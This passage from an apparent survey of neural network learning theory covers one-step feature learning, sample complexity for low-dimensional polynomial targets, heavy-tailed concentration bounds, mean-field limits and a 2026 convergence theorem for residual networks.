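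Ba and colleagues then fitted the output weights on fresh data by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the weights). With a learning rate that stays fixed as the network grows, the step always improves on the random features, but the network still does no better than the best linear predictor. When the learning rate grows like √m, the update is as large as the initial weight matrix, and for certain targets the network beats every kernel in the comparison. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) studies the one-step problem for inputs from structured Gaussian mixtures.

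Damian and colleagues asked how many examples such a step saves. Their target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r of the d input directions. The algorithm subtracts the constant and linear parts of the labels and takes one large step on the first layer, with a weight decay that deletes the initial weights. It then draws new random biases and trains only the output weights, which is a convex problem. For a unit weight vector w, the average gradient is proportional to

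E[f⋆(x) 1{w·x ≥ 0} x] = Mw/√(2π) + terms of order 1/d,

where M is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target f⋆. Mw always lies in the relevant r directions, so after the step nearly all neurons do as well.

The leading term has length of order 1/√d. An average over n examples has an error of order 1/√n in each coordinate, hence √(d/n) for the whole vector, which is smaller than the signal only if n exceeds d². The theorem requires, up to logarithms, order

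d²r + drᵖ

examples and a width of order rᵖ, compared with dᵖ examples for a kernel. For d = 1,000, r = 2, p = 5 and constants of 1, that is two million examples instead of 10¹⁵. The extra factor d in the second term arises because both stages use the same data. Fresh data for the second stage reduce it to rᵖ, and Damian and colleagues believe that a more careful proof could do this without new data. The learned features also carry over: another polynomial in the same r directions takes about rᵖ new examples, whatever the value of d.

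The theorem needs M to have full rank r. Each halving of M's smallest non-zero eigenvalue (in absolute value) can multiply the error bound by up to 2ᵖ and the number of examples needed by up to 4ᵖ. The guarantee holds with probability 0.99, not 1 − δ for arbitrarily small δ. The rank condition excludes x₁³ − 3x₁, whose second derivative averages to zero. For such targets, Damian and colleagues prove that any method relying on approximate correlations between the labels and chosen functions needs those correlations to an accuracy of about d^(−p/4). If sampling error behaved like the worst-case error in this result, gradient descent would need at least d^(p/2) examples. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, because sampling errors are random rather than adversarial.

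In their experiment, with d = 10, half the target's variance came from a component quadratic in x₁ and half from a component of degree four. The two-stage algorithm reached almost zero excess risk even at width 100. Random features and the tangent kernel learned only the quadratic component.

### Polynomials of degree three and higher

The terms in Damian and colleagues' first gradient have heavier tails than Bernstein's inequality allows. Each term is a label (a polynomial of degree p in Gaussians) times a coordinate of x, so even for p = 2 it behaves like a product of three Gaussians.

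For a standard Gaussian Z, P(|Z|ᵏ > t) = P(|Z| > t^(1/k)), which falls like exp(−t^(2/k)/2). At k = 2 this is the exponential tail of a squared Gaussian. At k = 3 the tail falls like exp(−t^(2/3)/2), and E exp(s|Z|³) is infinite for every s > 0 because sz³ eventually exceeds z²/2, so Chernoff's method does not apply. The variable |Z|ᵏ is sub-Weibull with θ = k/2. *Some notes on concentration for α-subexponential random variables* (2020) uses the inverse parameter α = 1/θ, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

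For sums of independent terms, a replacement for Bernstein's inequality appears in *Random Fourier Signature Features* (2023). Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent with mean zero and E exp((|Xᵢ|/K)^α) ≤ 2 for some α below 1. Then

P(|Σᵢ Xᵢ| ≥ C(2√(nt) + √2 · 4^(1/α) t^(1/α))) ≤ 2exp(−t),

where C is K times a constant that depends on α. The first part is the Gaussian one, and the second replaces the term proportional to t in Bernstein's inequality. The constant is about 5,900 for α = 2/3, so the theorem is useful for rates and useless for numbers.

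The Gaussian part is larger while t is below order n^(1/(k−1)). The table gives the smallest failure probability for which this holds with a million terms.

| Degree k | Tail of one term | Largest t | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | exp(−t^(2/3)/2) | 177 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| 4 | exp(−t^(1/2)/2) | 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | exp(−t^(2/5)/2) | 6.6 | 0.003 |

With a target of degree four, the gradient terms have degree five. If d = m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, a proof that controls every coordinate of every neuron's gradient needs t ≈ 19. At that t, the Gaussian part dominates only from about 68 million examples, while d² is one million. Since t grows only logarithmically in d and m, the heavy part eventually disappears from the rate, but it may remain at realistic sizes.

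Some quantities are polynomials in all the data at once and do not split into independent terms. If Q is a polynomial of degree k in any number of independent Gaussians, with standard deviation s, then for q ≥ 2

(E|Q − E Q|^q)^(1/q) ≤ (q − 1)^(k/2) s.

Markov's inequality with q = (t/(es))^(2/k) turns this into

P(|Q − E Q| > t) ≤ exp(−(t/(es))^(2/k)),

valid when the exponent is at least 2 in size. The bound applies the heaviest tail at every t. Sharper inequalities have several levels. Götze, Sambale and Sinulis (2019), in *Concentration inequalities for polynomials in α-sub-exponential random variables*, prove them for variables with any tail of this type. For a cubic polynomial in Gaussians the levels fall like exp(−ct²), exp(−ct) and exp(−ct^(2/3)), each with its own norms of the coefficients, and the Hanson–Wright inequality is the quadratic case with two levels. Latała had already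 found matching upper and lower bounds on the moments of Gaussian polynomials in which no variable is squared, a result that *Concentration inequalities for non-Lipschitz functions with bounded derivatives of higher order* (2013) describes as a breakthrough. The heavy tail is therefore a property of the polynomials, and no better proof will remove it.

### Very wide networks as distributions of neurons

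With the 1/m scaling, many training steps can be analysed if the width m is large enough. Each neuron's updates depend on the other neurons only through the output f, which is an average over all of them. In the limit of infinite width, called the mean-field limit, this average is deterministic at every time, and the neurons form a probability distribution that evolves by a fixed equation.

Concentration enters through a comparison. For each real neuron, define an ideal neuron that starts from the same random weights but moves as if the output were the deterministic limit. The ideal neurons never interact, so they stay independent throughout training, and the average over them is within order 1/√m of its mean. Suppose the activation is smooth and the equations of motion change by at most Λ per unit of distance. The distance D between real and ideal neurons then satisfies dD/dt ≤ Λ(D + C/√m),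 which gives

D(t) ≤ (C/√m)(exp(Λt) − 1).

With Λ = C = 1, the bound requires about 300 neurons for an accuracy of 0.1 at time 1 and about 50 billion at time 10. This exponential growth is a worst case, but without a further stability argument the bound is useful only for short training times. Damian and colleagues object that the mean-field results give no explicit convergence rates and require unrealistically wide networks.

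The limit itself can converge to a global minimum. Hajjar and colleagues credit Chizat and Bach with a proof for two-layer networks, and Nguyen and Pham with extensions to deeper ones. With standard independent, mean-zero initial weights, these results cover at most three layers, which is consistent with Hajjar and colleagues' finding that deeper networks start at a stationary point.

### Training without a fixed kernel

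Recent theorems that cover training in which the weights move far from their initial values usually assume a simple data model. Dana and colleagues' result for networks of logarithmic width assumes nearly orthogonal inputs, and Tsikouras and colleagues' result for SGD assumes Gaussian inputs and noise-free linear labels.

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, study residual networks trained on squared error by gradient descent with weight decay. The training inputs must have a joint probability density but don't have to be independent, and the labels can be arbitrary. The regularised loss falls at every step until the weights are small, and the iterates enter a neighbourhood of the global minimisers of the training loss.

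The conditions on the network and the training are heavier:

- Every layer must be an analytic function, which excludes ReLU.
- One layer must have more than nd parameters for n examples with d-dimensional inputs and outputs. For 10,000 examples and d = 100 that is a million, the size of one 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix.
- The point where all weights are zero must be a stationary point of the training loss.
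- Outside a region of small gradients, the gradient must satisfy a dissipativity condition, which keeps the weights from running off to infinity. Its constant limits the weight decay.

The proof uses no concentration inequality for the kernel. It uses the fact that an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero, so the matrix of output gradients has full rank at almost every weight setting. The result holds with probability one over the inputs, rather than the 1 − δ of the earlier theorems. But full rank implies only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive, while concentration bounds it below by a number such as λ₀/2. At step s the loss shrinks by a factor that depends on a positive quantity μₛ. The theorem gives no positive lower bound on μₛ that holds throughout training, so it does not bound the number of steps needed to make the loss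 small.
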